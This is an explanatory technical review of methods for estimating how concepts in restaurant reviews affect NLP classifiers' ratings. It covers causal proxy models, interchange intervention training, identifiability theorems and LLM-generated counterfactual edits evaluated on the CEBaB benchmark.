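The main test used images of three handwritten digits, each a 0, 1 or 5. The surrogate imitated four classifiers. Its predictions were right 93.6% of the time for the classifier that predicted the first digit, 93.9% for the one that predicted whether the whole number was odd or even, 88.2% for the one that predicted whether the last two digits were equal, and 51.6% for the one that predicted the sum of the digits.

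Pan and colleagues then trained the surrogate further on images it generated. They sampled new concept values, decoded them into images, ran the classifiers on those images, and fitted the surrogate to the classifiers' outputs. Accuracy rose to 96.0%, 95.3%, 94.5% and 73.2%.

This extra training partly improves counterfactual fidelity, although Pan and colleagues present it as a way to imitate the classifier more closely with limited data. Sampled concept values need not follow the correlations in the original data. Doing the same for the toy classifier would add reviews with good food and bad service to the training set, and the proxy 3 × food would no longer fit.

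SurroCBM's evaluation only counts correct predictions on single images. SurroCBM has a decoder, so Pan and colleagues could have generated an image, changed one concept, generated it again, run the classifier on both images, and compared the change in its output with the change the decision tree predicted. They used interventions only to find out what the concepts meant, so SurroCBM's counterfactual fidelity is unknown.

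### What observational data cannot settle

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that, in general, a model's counterfactual predictions can be wrong however closely it fits the data and however much data there is.

Here, a "model" is a whole process, including the equations that generate the observed concepts V, the function that turns V and some unobserved factors into the input X, and the classifier that produces the prediction Ŷ. A class of models is the set of all such processes whose classifier takes a certain kind of input. In the black-box class, the classifier takes X itself, such as the pixels of a photograph. In the concept-based class, it takes all the observed concepts and nothing else.

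A query P( Ŷ under W = w′ | X = x ) is the probability that each prediction would have had for this particular input if the concepts W had had the values w′. Hwang and colleagues call a class of models causally interpretable for a query if any two models in the class with the same joint distribution P(V, X, Ŷ) also give the same answer to the query. The definition allows unlimited data, but only observational data.

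Their first result is that the black-box class is never causally interpretable, whatever the causal graph and whichever observed concepts the query changes. They illustrate it with classifiers that rate faces as attractive or not. In one model, the prediction depends on whether the person is smiling. In another, it depends on an unobserved factor that coincides with smiling in all the data but doesn't change when the smile is intervened on. The two models produce identical data. Under the first, a smiling man would not have been rated attractive without the smile, but under the second he still would have been.

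The proof shows where the gap lies. It writes the answer as a sum over all the inputs x′ that might have existed, and each term multiplies two quantities:

(the classifier's output on x′) × (the probability that the actual input was x and the changed one would have been x′).

Anyone who can run N can find the first quantity. The second concerns the missing counterfactual input, and observational data do not determine it. In this theorem, "black-box" therefore means any classifier that takes raw input, whether or not its workings are secret.

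Models that use only concepts avoid this gap but can have another. In a second example, smiling affects whether a face has high cheekbones, and the classifier predicts "attractive" if the person smiles or has high cheekbones. If a smiling man with high cheekbones were not smiling, the classifier would still predict "attractive" only if his cheekbones still looked high. Hwang and colleagues construct two sets of equations that fit the same data but give different probabilities that it would. The probability is 0.3 under one set and 0.5 under the other, where high cheekbones on the smiling face are evidence of high cheekbones on the unsmiling one.

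A concept-based class is causally interpretable for a query if and only if its classifier uses no concept downstream of the changed ones, apart from the changed ones themselves. In the example, a model that uses all the observed concepts therefore fails for smiling but passes for gender, which has no effect on the other two concepts. In CEBaB's graph, no concept causes another, so a model that used all four labels would pass for every query. In LIBERTy's nurse data, gender affects the department, so a model that used both would fail on a query about gender.

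Hwang and colleagues checked the rule on 60,000 artificial images of coloured digits, in which the digit influences whether a bar appears at the top. Of the four proxy models, the one that used digit, colour and bar matched the classifier's outputs most accurately, but its estimates of how changing the digit would affect those outputs were far off. The model without the bar matched the outputs less accurately but estimated the effect of changing the digit correctly.

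When a class passes, they also give a formula for the answer: predict the concepts from the input, replace the changed one, and apply the classifier to the result. The S-Learner does essentially this, but the guarantee covers only classifiers that use nothing but the concepts. That includes the S-Learner's regression but not N, so on CEBaB the theorem supports the S-Learner's answers only as answers about the regression's own behaviour.

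The toy example also shows that the theorem depends on an unstated premise. Both 2 × food + 1 × service and 3 × food are concept-based, and neither concept causes the other, so the class meets the theorem's stated conditions. Yet for a review with good food and good service, changing the food to bad gives an output of −1 under the first formula and −3 under the second. The formula for the answer requires the classifier's output for bad food with good service, but the data contains no such review. The theorem holds only if the combinations of concepts that an intervention creates also occur naturally, a condition known in causal inference as positivity.

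### Proxies trained on counterfactual pairs

Causal proxy models learn from pairs of texts, each consisting of an original and an approximate counterfactual. The theorem assumes that all the evidence is observational, so whether it applies to these models depends on where the pairs come from.

If the second text is a person's edit of the first, the pair provides new evidence. The unknown quantity in the proof is the joint probability of the actual input and the input that would have existed under the intervention, and a collection of true pairs would be a sample from that distribution. Two models that implied different effects of service would then also predict different pairs, so the impossibility result no longer applies. The proxy could still be wrong, because it has a limited number of pairs to learn from and learns how N responds to the changes that editors actually made, including accidental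 ones.

Wu and colleagues also train proxies on pairs that are easier to obtain, in which the second text is another diner's matching review. Anyone can assemble these pairs from the original reviews and their labels, so they add no information to the observational data, and the theorem still applies in full. Using them requires the further assumption that a stranger's review with matching labels can stand in for the one the original diner would have written. How well that assumption holds depends on which labels are used for matching.

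## How causal proxy models are built and trained

A causal proxy model (CPM) starts as a copy of the classifier N. Researchers then train it to predict what N would return if one concept in the text were different. Wu and colleagues posted the method in 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They built two versions. In the input version, the user specifies the intervention by adding a special token to the end of the review (tokens are the words or parts of words that language models process). In the hidden-state version, the user leaves the review unchanged and overwrites part of the proxy's internal state.

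### Where the training pairs come from

Both versions learn from pairs of texts whose labels differ in exactly one concept. Wu and colleagues made one set of pairs from CEBaB's human edits and another by matching reviews from different diners.

The 19,684 human pairs come from the inclusive training set. One pair is "Great food, poor and very snobbish service." and "Great food, very good service." Wu and colleagues use pairs in both directions, so this one gives an example of service changing from bad to good and another of it changing from good to bad.

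They drew the sampled pairs only from the 1,755 texts of the exclusive training set, pairing texts that have the same labels on three concepts and different labels on the fourth. This produced 74,574 pairs, or about 42 per text, because a review with a common combination of labels has many possible partners.

A sampled pair can differ in more than its labels show. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the first review praises the food but calls the restaurant "a terrible place for lunch or dinner". The second praises both the food and the service and recommends the restaurant. The only labelled difference is that service went from unknown to positive, but the verdict on the restaurant also reversed, so N's response to the pair includes its response to that reversal. Over thousands of pairs, random differences partly cancel out, but differences that regularly accompany good service do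 not.

The sampled collection also includes null-effect pairs, in which the two texts are identical. These represent interventions that set a concept to the value it already has, so the output should not change.

### A frozen classifier and a proxy that starts as its copy

The proxy P has the same architecture as the classifier N and starts with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Wu and colleagues then train P to predict N's outputs while keeping N's weights frozen. If training could also change N, the two models could agree by both returning one fixed output for every text, and P would no longer describe the original classifier.

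The proxy P starts with the weights of the classifier N, so it already gives N's output on every unmodified review. It only has to learn from a small dataset how an intervention changes the rating, not how to rate a restaurant.

Starting a CPM from N's weights requires access to them, which a user of a black box would not have. The training losses need only N's outputs, so a CPM could start from another pretrained network instead. But Wu and colleagues started all their CPMs from N's weights, so their results apply to developers explaining their own models. The results don't show how well the method would work for someone who can only send texts to N and read its outputs.

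### The imitation loss

The first part of the training objective, the imitation loss, is a smoothed form of the distillation loss from the previous section, CE( N(x), P(x) ), on the original text x. Wu and colleagues divide both models' raw category scores by a temperature of 2 before comparing the outputs. If N's raw scores for three categories are 4, 2 and 0, the usual conversion gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. After division by 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This gives the smaller probabilities more influence on the loss, so P has to match N's probabilities for its second- and third-ranked categories more closely.

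Because P starts as a copy of N, this loss is at or near its minimum when training begins. Its purpose is to keep P close to N on ordinary reviews while the other losses change P's weights.

### The input version: a token for each intervention

The input version, which Wu and colleagues call CPM-IN, has one extra token for each combination of a concept and a new value. CEBaB has four concepts with three values each, so twelve tokens are added. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, and the lists for these twelve start out random and acquire meaning only through training.

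Let x̃ be the approximate counterfactual and t the token for the intervention. The second loss is

counterfactual loss (input version) = CE( N(x̃), P(x followed by t) ).

The classifier N processes the edited text, and the proxy P is trained to produce the same output from the original text plus the token. The total loss is the imitation loss plus three times the counterfactual loss.

Suppose N sorts reviews into low, middle and high, and returns (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) for the review about snobbish service and (0.05, 0.15, 0.80) for the version edited to make service positive. These numbers are invented. At the start of training, the random token probably changes P's output very little, so P still returns something close to (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). Ignoring the temperature, the counterfactual loss is then 1.44. It would reach its minimum, 0.61, if P returned exactly (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). Training adjusts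 both the token's numbers and P's weights to reduce this loss. Meanwhile, the imitation loss trains P to keep returning (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) when there is no token.

Once training is over, the user can ask about a review that nobody has edited, such as the one about excellent lobster and a rude waiter. The user appends the token for positive service, runs P, runs N on the unmodified review, and subtracts:

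estimated effect = P(x followed by t) − N(x).

If P returns (0.05, 0.25, 0.70) and N returns (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), the estimated effect is (−0.05, −0.35, +0.40). The user needs no counterfactual text or labels for the lobster review. The token specifies only the new value of the service, so P must infer from the text that the service was bad before.

This formula does not include P's own output on the unmodified review, so small errors in P's imitation of N do not affect the estimate directly. They matter more if P is used in place of N, as Wu and colleagues suggest, to both rate reviews and explain the ratings.

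### Interchange intervention training

The hidden-state version adapts a technique from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021). An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source. It replaces part of the network's internal state in the base run with the same part from the source run, then lets the base run continue to the output.

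Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that decides whether two inputs, a and b, are both true (1) or not (0). The network computes two internal values,

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b,

and returns "true" if their sum is greater than 1. It gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The sum is 1.05 when both are true, and at most 0.55 otherwise.

Suppose the designer wants h₁ to represent a and h₂ to represent b. One can test this with a base in which only b is true and a source in which only a is true. The swap takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base. If each value represented its own input, the network would now return "true", since a is true in the source and b is true in the base. But the sum is 0.95, so it returns "false". The network gets six of the 32 possible swaps wrong, even though its output is correct on every ordinary input.

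Interchange intervention training compares a network's output after a swap with the output of a simple causal model after the same swap, and uses the difference as a training signal. In the example, the causal model is a program that computes "a and b". A single training step on one swap corrected all six errors and left the ordinary answers unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is an accurate simplified description of how the network works, a relation they call causal abstraction. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) relies on the same guarantee for networks that predict glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The software library *pyvene* (2024), which is used for interventions on neural networks, also supports this kind of training.

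The guarantee does not apply to CPMs because it requires a program that gives the correct output for every swap, and no such program exists for a classifier of restaurant reviews. Wu and colleagues instead use N's output on the approximate counterfactual as the target, which they have only for their training pairs.

### The hidden-state version: a slice from another review

In the hidden-state version, or CPM-HI, each concept has its own slice of P's internal state, a fixed block of numbers at one layer and one token position. Let H be the slice for the concept that changes, and let s be a source review that has the concept's new value. The loss is

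counterfactual loss (hidden-state version) = CE( N(x̃), P(x) with H taken from s ).

For BERT, the slice for service is a block of 192 numbers at the tenth of the model's twelve layers. A training step on the snobbish-service review goes as follows, with "Lovely waitress, cold pizza" as an invented source:

1. P processes the waitress review, and the training program stores the 192 service numbers at layer 10.
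2. P processes the snobbish-service review up to the same layer, and the program overwrites its 192 service numbers with the stored ones.
3. P completes the last two layers and returns its output.
4. The program compares this output with N's output for "Great food, very good service." and adjusts P's weights.

P receives neither the edited review nor a token in this step, so the source's slice is its only information about the intervention. The loss can therefore fall only if the slice encodes that the service was good. The target comes from a review that describes great food, while the source contains a complaint about the pizza. If the service slice also encoded that complaint, P's output would move towards a lower rating and the loss would rise.

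Geiger and colleagues explain that each training step corrects the weights in the first ten layers twice, because both reviews pass through those layers. The correction from the source review changes what P encodes in the service slice, and the correction from the base review changes what P encodes outside it.

The source can be any training review with the right label. Wu and colleagues note that an ideal source would share only the target concept's value with the text it helps to imitate, because then nothing else in the slice could be useful, but they do not require this when they draw sources. Null-effect pairs also discourage the slice from carrying other content. If the source and the base both describe good service, swapping the slice should leave the output unchanged, so any other content in the source's slice that changes the output raises the loss.

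Following advice from Geiger and colleagues, they add a concept-prediction loss. A small neural network receives each slice and predicts the label of the concept to which the slice belongs:

concept-prediction loss = Σ CE( correct label, predicted label ), summed over the four concepts.

The concept-prediction loss trains P to store the service label in the service slice, but it does not by itself make P's rating depend on that slice correctly. The full objective is the sum of the imitation loss, the concept-prediction loss, and three times the counterfactual loss.

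To estimate the effect of good service on the lobster review, the user randomly draws a training review with good service, runs P on it, and copies its service slice into P's run on the lobster review. The estimate is again P's output minus N(x). The user needs no rewritten lobster review but must keep some labelled reviews, or at least their slices. The concept-prediction network can also supply the labels, and Wu and colleagues found that this works about as well. The estimate varies slightly with the review drawn, and averaging over several draws would reduce this variation.

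| | Input version | Hidden-state version |
|---|---|---|
| How the user specifies good service | learned token after the review | slice from a review with good service |
| Losses and their weights | imitation 1, counterfactual 3 | imitation 1, concept prediction 1, counterfactual 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00008 (0.001 for the LSTM) |
| Texts per training step | 128 | 256 |
| Needed for an estimate | the review, N and P | the review, N, P and a labelled source review |

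### When training stops

Wu and colleagues train for at most 30 passes through the data. At regular intervals they compute the cosine distance between predicted and measured effects on CEBaB's development set, and stop training if the distance no longer improves.

The development set contains human-edited reviews, so even when a CPM is trained only on sampled pairs, the choice of when to stop training depends on those edits. Anyone without edited reviews would need another stopping rule and might get a worse proxy.

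Using cosine distance also has a drawback. In one training run of the hidden-state version for BERT, cosine distance reached a low point while L2 distance and the difference of norms were still falling, so P had learned the direction of the effects before it finished learning their size. Wu and colleagues suggest that future work may need to choose the stopping metric based on what the user wants to know.

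### Where the slices are

The place from which the slices come is the intervention site. Wu and colleagues used these sites:

| Classifier | Layer | Position | Slice per concept | Size of the whole state | Numbers outside the slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 of 12 | first token | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 8 of 12 | first token | 192 | 768 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 12 of 12 | last token | 192 | 768 | 0 |
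| LSTM | sentence summary | whole text | 64 | 300 | 44 |

Wu and colleagues chose the sites by testing every second layer of the larger models and slices of 1, 16, 64, 128 and 192 numbers. Deeper layers and wider slices usually worked better, though widening the slices had diminishing returns. For BERT and RoBERTa, the last layer was slightly worse than the best earlier one. The researchers think this is because the remaining layers help the model process the information in the slices. GPT-2 does not fit this explanation, since its best site is the last layer.

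The sites used for the main results were chosen because they scored best on the test set. This gives the hidden-state version a small advantage in any comparison on the same texts, because its site suits those texts in particular.

The width of 192 is also the largest that fits, because four slices of 192 fill all 768 numbers of BERT's state at that position. This leaves none for anything other than the four labelled concepts. If P's prediction depends on the meal being overpriced, P has to store that information in one of the four slices or at another token position.

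BERT has a separate state for each token, and layers 11 and 12 can still combine the first token's state with the rest. This can preserve unlabelled information during a swap, but it also preserves the old value of the concept. When the user overwrites the service slice of the lobster review, the states for "rude waiter" remain unchanged, so P has to learn to give them little weight whenever the slice encodes good service.

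GPT-2 has no such route around the slices, because its site is the last token of the last layer, followed only by the classification head, which turns the state into scores for the star ratings. Everything in the review that affects P's rating must therefore pass through one of the four slices, even if it is unrelated to food, service, ambiance or noise.

If the head were linear, each slice would add its own amount to each star rating's score, regardless of what the other slices contained. The instructions for Wu and colleagues' code, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, load a BERT classifier with a nonlinear head. If the GPT-2 classifier also has a nonlinear head, its slices can influence each other's effects after a swap, but only in the head.

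### Which words act through which concept

Wu and colleagues also use the slices to find which words affect P's rating through a particular concept. They adapt integrated gradients, a method that assigns each word a share of a model's output. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The method starts with a blank text made of padding tokens and blends in the numbers that represent the real review, here in 50 steps. It averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the real and the blank input.

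The adapted version follows the gradient only through the slice H of one concept. For an input number xⱼ,

gradient through H = (change in output per change in H) × (change in H per change in xⱼ).

For GPT-2, the four restricted gradients add up to the ordinary gradient, because every path from the text to the output passes through a slice. For BERT, their sum leaves out the paths through other token positions.

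The published example is a review that begins "the music was too loud", calls the decorations tasteless, and then praises the waiters and the pasta. Wu and colleagues computed how the words contribute to a positive rating, counting "positive" and "very positive" together. They also give a score for each concept, apparently the sum over all the words. All the models in the comparison predicted a neutral rating.

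| Model | Ambiance | Food | Noise | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, the fine-tuned BERT | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.26 |
| Proxy trained without slice swaps | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Proxy trained without concept prediction | −0.24 | +1.11 | −0.98 | +1.16 |
| Full hidden-state CPM | −0.61 | −0.88 | −1.34 | +1.75 |

The proxy trained without slice swaps gets its highest score for noise, although the review complains about noise. Training its slices to predict the concept labels did not make them affect the rating in the matching direction. In the proxy trained with swaps but without concept prediction, all four scores have signs that agree with the review. "Loud" contributes most negatively through the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" contribute positively through the service slice. "Delicious" also contributes through the service slice, an error that Wu and colleagues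 acknowledge and say could help with debugging.

The example in the main text uses this partly trained variant. The full CPM, whose scores appear in the appendix, has a food score of −0.88 for a review that praises the pasta. The food score was between +0.62 and +1.54 after each of the first six passes through the data, and became negative late in training. So the claim that the slices gradually come to represent their concepts holds for noise and service in this example, but not for food.

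The negative score may be harmless, because integrated gradients measure contributions relative to the blank text, and P may treat that text as unexpectedly favourable about food. But the same uncertainty then applies to the scores whose signs look right, and one review is not enough to resolve it. The attributions also describe P, which is a different network from N after training. Deleting the praise of the pasta and running N again would directly test whether N responds to those words.

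## How well causal proxy models predict concept effects

Wu and colleagues tested both versions of the causal proxy model on CEBaB by using them to explain four classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM), each fine-tuned to predict ratings of one to five stars. The scores below are from their 2022 preprint, averaged over three training runs.

The table gives L2 errors, so lower is better. "Best of 2022" is the lowest error for that classifier among the methods in Abraham and colleagues' comparison. The GPT-3 columns show an alternative approach, in which a large language model writes the edited review and N then rates it.

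| Classifier | Best of 2022 | Input version, sampled pairs | Hidden-state version, sampled pairs | GPT-3, sampled pairs | Input version, human edits | Hidden-state version, human edits | GPT-3, human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
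| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The proxies beat the earlier methods in 47 of 48 comparisons (two versions, two kinds of training pair, four classifiers and three distances). They tie in the other, the difference of norms for RoBERTa with sampled pairs (0.45 for both). Wu and colleagues' claim that both versions win by a large margin in every setting is very nearly true.

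For a CPM, the L2 error is the distance between N's output on the edited review and P's prediction of that output, because the measured effect and the estimate both subtract N(x) and the term cancels. Always predicting "no effect" would probably give an error of about 0.8 for BERT. Proxies trained on sampled pairs reduce that error by roughly a quarter, and those trained on human edits reduce it by a little under half, so even the best proxy still has a large error on a typical pair.

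A randomly drawn review gets a cosine distance of 0.53 for BERT, which is the right baseline for the proxies. They score 0.46 and 0.45 with sampled pairs, a modest improvement, and 0.35 and 0.36 with human edits.

### Why human edits help more than sampled pairs

Sampled pairs produce much worse proxies than human pairs, even though there are nearly four times as many of them. The training loss suggests that this is because the same review appears in many sampled pairs, each time with a different partner. N rates those partners differently, and the original review doesn't determine which partner's rating P must match, so P does best by predicting roughly their average. If N gives one partner four stars and another five, both with full confidence, P should split its probability equally between four and five stars, which is a distance of 0.71 from either of N's outputs.

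A human edit keeps most of the original review's other content, so the original text contains much more information about N's output on the edited review. For example, P can learn that a very negative review stays fairly negative after someone edits it to describe the waiter more favorably.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the approximate counterfactuals, but two other differences could contribute. The human pairs draw on 11,728 distinct texts and the sampled pairs on only 1,755, so P learns N's response to far more texts when it is trained on the human pairs. The test pairs are also human edits, written by the same pool of workers under the same instructions. A proxy trained on human edits can learn these workers' habits, including their usual accidental changes, which improves its score on the benchmark.

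The GPT-3 results give some evidence about the first difference. GPT-3 saw only a handful of pairs at a time, yet its error for BERT fell from 0.71 to 0.45 when the examples were human edits. So the kind of pair can matter a lot even with very little data. The second difference is harder to rule out, because GPT-3 could also pick up the workers' style from a few examples.

### What drives the improvement

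The S-Learner's BERT error fell by only 0.01 when Wu and colleagues gave it the human edits as extra data. To find out which part of the CPM's training matters, they removed one loss at a time from the hidden-state version. They also tested an untrained proxy, which is N itself with a slice of its internal state swapped. These are the L2 errors with human edits, and the macro-F1 of the proxy as a classifier:

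| Classifier | Full training | No concept-prediction loss | No interchange loss | No training | Macro-F1, full training | Macro-F1, no interchange loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| LSTM | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Without the interchange loss, the proxy predicts effects about as badly as an untrained one. Storing the right labels in the slices barely helps if nothing trains the output to depend on them. Dropping the concept-prediction loss worsens predictions by 0.02 for every classifier. For most classifiers, this difference is within the variation between training runs, but it is always in the same direction.

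In the last column, RoBERTa's macro-F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.39. This is odd because the imitation loss is still there to keep P close to N, so P should remain a good classifier. The stopping rule may be the cause. Training stops according to cosine distance, and a network with random weights gets a better cosine distance (0.51 for RoBERTa) than an untrained copy of N (0.93). Without the interchange loss, the rule may therefore stop training at a point where P has drifted away from N.

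Wu and colleagues conclude that the hidden-state version does well mainly because interchange training localises each concept in its own slice. The ablation doesn't quite show this, because removing the interchange loss also removes N's outputs on the edited reviews, which no other loss uses. The input version learns from those outputs without any slices, and with human edits it matches or slightly outperforms the hidden-state version for all four classifiers. The counterfactual target is therefore the better explanation for the low errors, since both versions use it. The slices make it possible to trace words through concepts.

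The slices carry the value of the concept. Wu and colleagues tested this by drawing the source review at random instead of choosing one with the new concept value. With human edits, the error rose from 0.47 to 0.72 for RoBERTa and from 0.41 to 0.58 for GPT-2. With sampled pairs, it rose from 0.60 to 0.74 for BERT, the same score as the best 2022 method. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what the source review conveys about the concept, but the test does not rule out that the slices also carry other information.

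### Using the proxy in place of the classifier

A CPM also rates ordinary reviews about as accurately as the original model, N. The fine-tuned BERT has a macro-F1 of 0.70, and its CPMs score between 0.67 and 0.70. RoBERTa also scores 0.70, and its CPMs score between 0.69 and 0.71. GPT-2 scores 0.65, and its CPMs match or beat that. The exception is the LSTM, which scores 0.60, while the input version of its CPM trained on human edits scores 0.54.

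Wu and colleagues therefore suggest deploying P instead of N, so that one model both rates the review and explains the rating. They measure how well this would work by replacing N with P in the error score:

self-explanation error = average of Dist( P(x̃) − P(x), P(x under the intervention) − P(x) ).

Here x̃ is the edited review, and "under the intervention" means with the added token or the swapped slice. The L2 errors for BERT are below, next to the errors for explaining N.

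| Proxy for BERT | Explaining N | Explaining itself |
|---|---|---|
| Input version, sampled pairs | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state version, sampled pairs | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input version, human edits | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Hidden-state version, human edits | 0.45 | 0.38 |

They report that both versions of the proxy explain themselves better than they explain N. The hidden-state version trained on human edits does so for every classifier and distance measure. The input version trained on sampled pairs does not. Its errors in explaining itself and in explaining N are identical to two decimals for all four classifiers and all three distances, and its macro-F1 also matches N's for all four. The published figures are consistent with this proxy having barely changed from N on ordinary text, but also with N's outputs having been used in the self-explanation test by mistake.

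The drop from 0.45 to 0.38 may also overstate the gain. If P is less confident than N, the L2 distances between its outputs shrink, whether or not P predicts its own behaviour any better. Cosine distance, which is less sensitive to confidence, fell from 0.36 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the three runs. There is probably some real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

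In the abstract of their 2023 conference paper, Wu and colleagues kept the claim that a CPM "can simply replace" the classifier. This is attractive for future decisions, because the explanation then concerns the model that makes the decision. But an explanation of P doesn't explain why N rejected someone's CV last year. Equal macro-F1 scores don't solve this problem, because they compare each model with human ratings, and two models can both score 0.70 while disagreeing about many individual reviews.

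A CPM's predictions of its own responses to edits still have an error of 0.38. With a regression on concept labels, by contrast, a user can read off exactly how the output changes with a label. Replacing N with a CPM is better described as switching to a model whose behaviour is somewhat easier to predict, and the new model would need its own testing before anyone relied on it. DiConStruct, by Moreira and colleagues, avoids this issue because it runs alongside the black-box classifier and leaves its predictions unchanged.

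### Removing a concept's influence

Wu and colleagues also tried using the hidden-state proxy for debiasing, which here means making the predicted rating ignore one concept. To debias the BERT proxy for food, they replaced the food slice of each test review's hidden state with one from a review that does not mention food. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for the other concepts also changed. They leave reducing these side effects to future work.

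Some of that side effect is unavoidable, because even a flawless intervention on food can change the correlation between service and the score. In a toy classifier that computes the score as 2 × food + 1 × service, that correlation is 0.45 if food and service vary independently. Removing food raises it to 1, because the score then depends on service alone.

The remaining correlation with food is equally hard to interpret. If food and service always agree, the score still tracks the food label perfectly after the food term is removed, because service carries the same information. For BERT, the debiasing may also be incomplete, with words about food still affecting the output through other token positions. Correlations cannot distinguish between these causes. A more direct test would compare the debiased proxy's output with N's output on the human edits in CEBaB that delete the opinion about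 food.

### Letting a language model write the edited review

If a language model can rewrite the lobster review so that the waiter is friendly, we can run N on both versions and subtract the outputs. We then don't need to train a second model to predict N's output.

Wu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. The prompt specified the desired change, such as positive mentions of service. It then gave six example pairs of reviews and human edits, chosen to match the starting label and overall rating of the review to be edited, and ended with that review. GPT-3 wrote the edit, N rated it, and the estimated effect was the difference between that rating and N(x).

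Given human edits as examples, GPT-3 did about as well as the proxies. It tied with both on L2 for BERT and was 0.01 to 0.02 behind for RoBERTa and GPT-2. For the LSTM, it beat both versions on all three distances, with an L2 error of 0.49 against 0.52 for the input version and 0.54 for the hidden-state version. This may be because the LSTM's proxy is itself an LSTM, so a weak language model has to predict how a strong one would respond to a text it hasn't seen, while the quality of GPT-3's edits doesn't depend on the classifier.

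When GPT-3 was given sampled pairs as examples, its L2 errors were clearly worse than the proxies'. Each prompt contained four pairs of unrelated reviews, and GPT-3 imitated them closely. In one original review, a diner had been excited to visit a celebrity chef's restaurant and was "really disappointed". GPT-3's version with good service reads "The service was amazing and the food was alright", which leaves out the disappointment and nearly everything else. A proxy averages out such incidental differences over thousands of training pairs, but a single generated text keeps them all. For BERT and RoBERTa, GPT-3 still predicted the size of the effects better than the proxies did.

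Generating about 4,000 reviews cost roughly $50 at 2022 prices, or just over a cent each. Wu and colleagues thought the cost and delay of querying GPT-3 might rule it out for some applications, and suggested using it alongside human editors to produce training data.

### Order-faithfulness

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023; ICLR 2024) takes the idea of generated edits much further. Gat and colleagues object to CPMs because every classifier needs its own proxy. They want explainers that work for any classifier and begin with a minimum requirement for such explainers.

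An explanation method S is order-faithful if it ranks interventions correctly by their average effect. For any two interventions A and B,

average S(A) > average S(B) if and only if CaCE(A) > CaCE(B).

The estimated effect sizes don't have to be right. For the toy classifier, where better food adds 4 and better service adds 2, a method that returned 40 for food and 3 for service would pass. The difference in averages fails when food and service always agree, because it gives 6 for both. LIBERTy's metric of the same name applies the idea to single texts and to each output category separately.

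Their theorem states that a method based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of interventions. It also states that for any non-causal method, which they define as any function of the observed data, and any process, there is a small modification of the process, a classifier and a pair of interventions that the method ranks wrongly. The proof of this second claim adds an unobserved confounder that reverses the order of the true effects without changing the observed texts. The non-causal method returns the same ranking with or without the confounder, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

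The first half is less impressive than it sounds. Its proof shows that N's expected output on an approximate counterfactual equals its expected output under the intervention. This holds if the approximation is good, but it is hard to establish that a particular edit or match is good. If a language model systematically makes the overall tone friendlier whenever it edits a text to describe better service, the estimated effect of service will be too large, and the ranking can be wrong.

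Matching is more vulnerable than editing to hidden confounders. It looks for another diner's review with the right labels, so it also uses only observed data, and the hidden confounder from the second half can bias its estimates too. Gat and colleagues consider only causal graphs from which the effect can be identified. This excludes that case for matching, but it also assumes away the problem they raise against competing methods. Editing starts from the original text, so anything the editor leaves unchanged stays constant, whether or not it is labelled.

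### Generated edits against matched reviews

The experiments compare the two approaches on CEBaB for five classifiers: fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama-2, which were only prompted. The generated edits came from ChatGPT, with or without three examples in the prompt, and from T5, a much smaller language model that Gat and colleagues fine-tuned on CEBaB's human edits.

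They also designed a better way of matching, in which a text encoder learns to place each review close to ChatGPT's edits of it and to valid matches, and far from edits of the wrong concept and from reviews that differ on other concepts. If the intervention makes service positive in the lobster review, the ideal neighbour is the same review with a friendly waiter, and the next best is another review with good food, ambiance and service. The method needs ChatGPT only to train the encoder. After that, finding a match is up to 1,000 times faster than generating an edit.

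Each method can use one counterfactual text or average N's output over ten. The table shows L2 errors for BERT, then the mean error over all five classifiers and all three distances.

| Source of the counterfactual text | BERT, one text | BERT, ten texts | Overall mean, one text | Overall mean, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 fine-tuned on human edits | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
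| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the learned encoder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted labels | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

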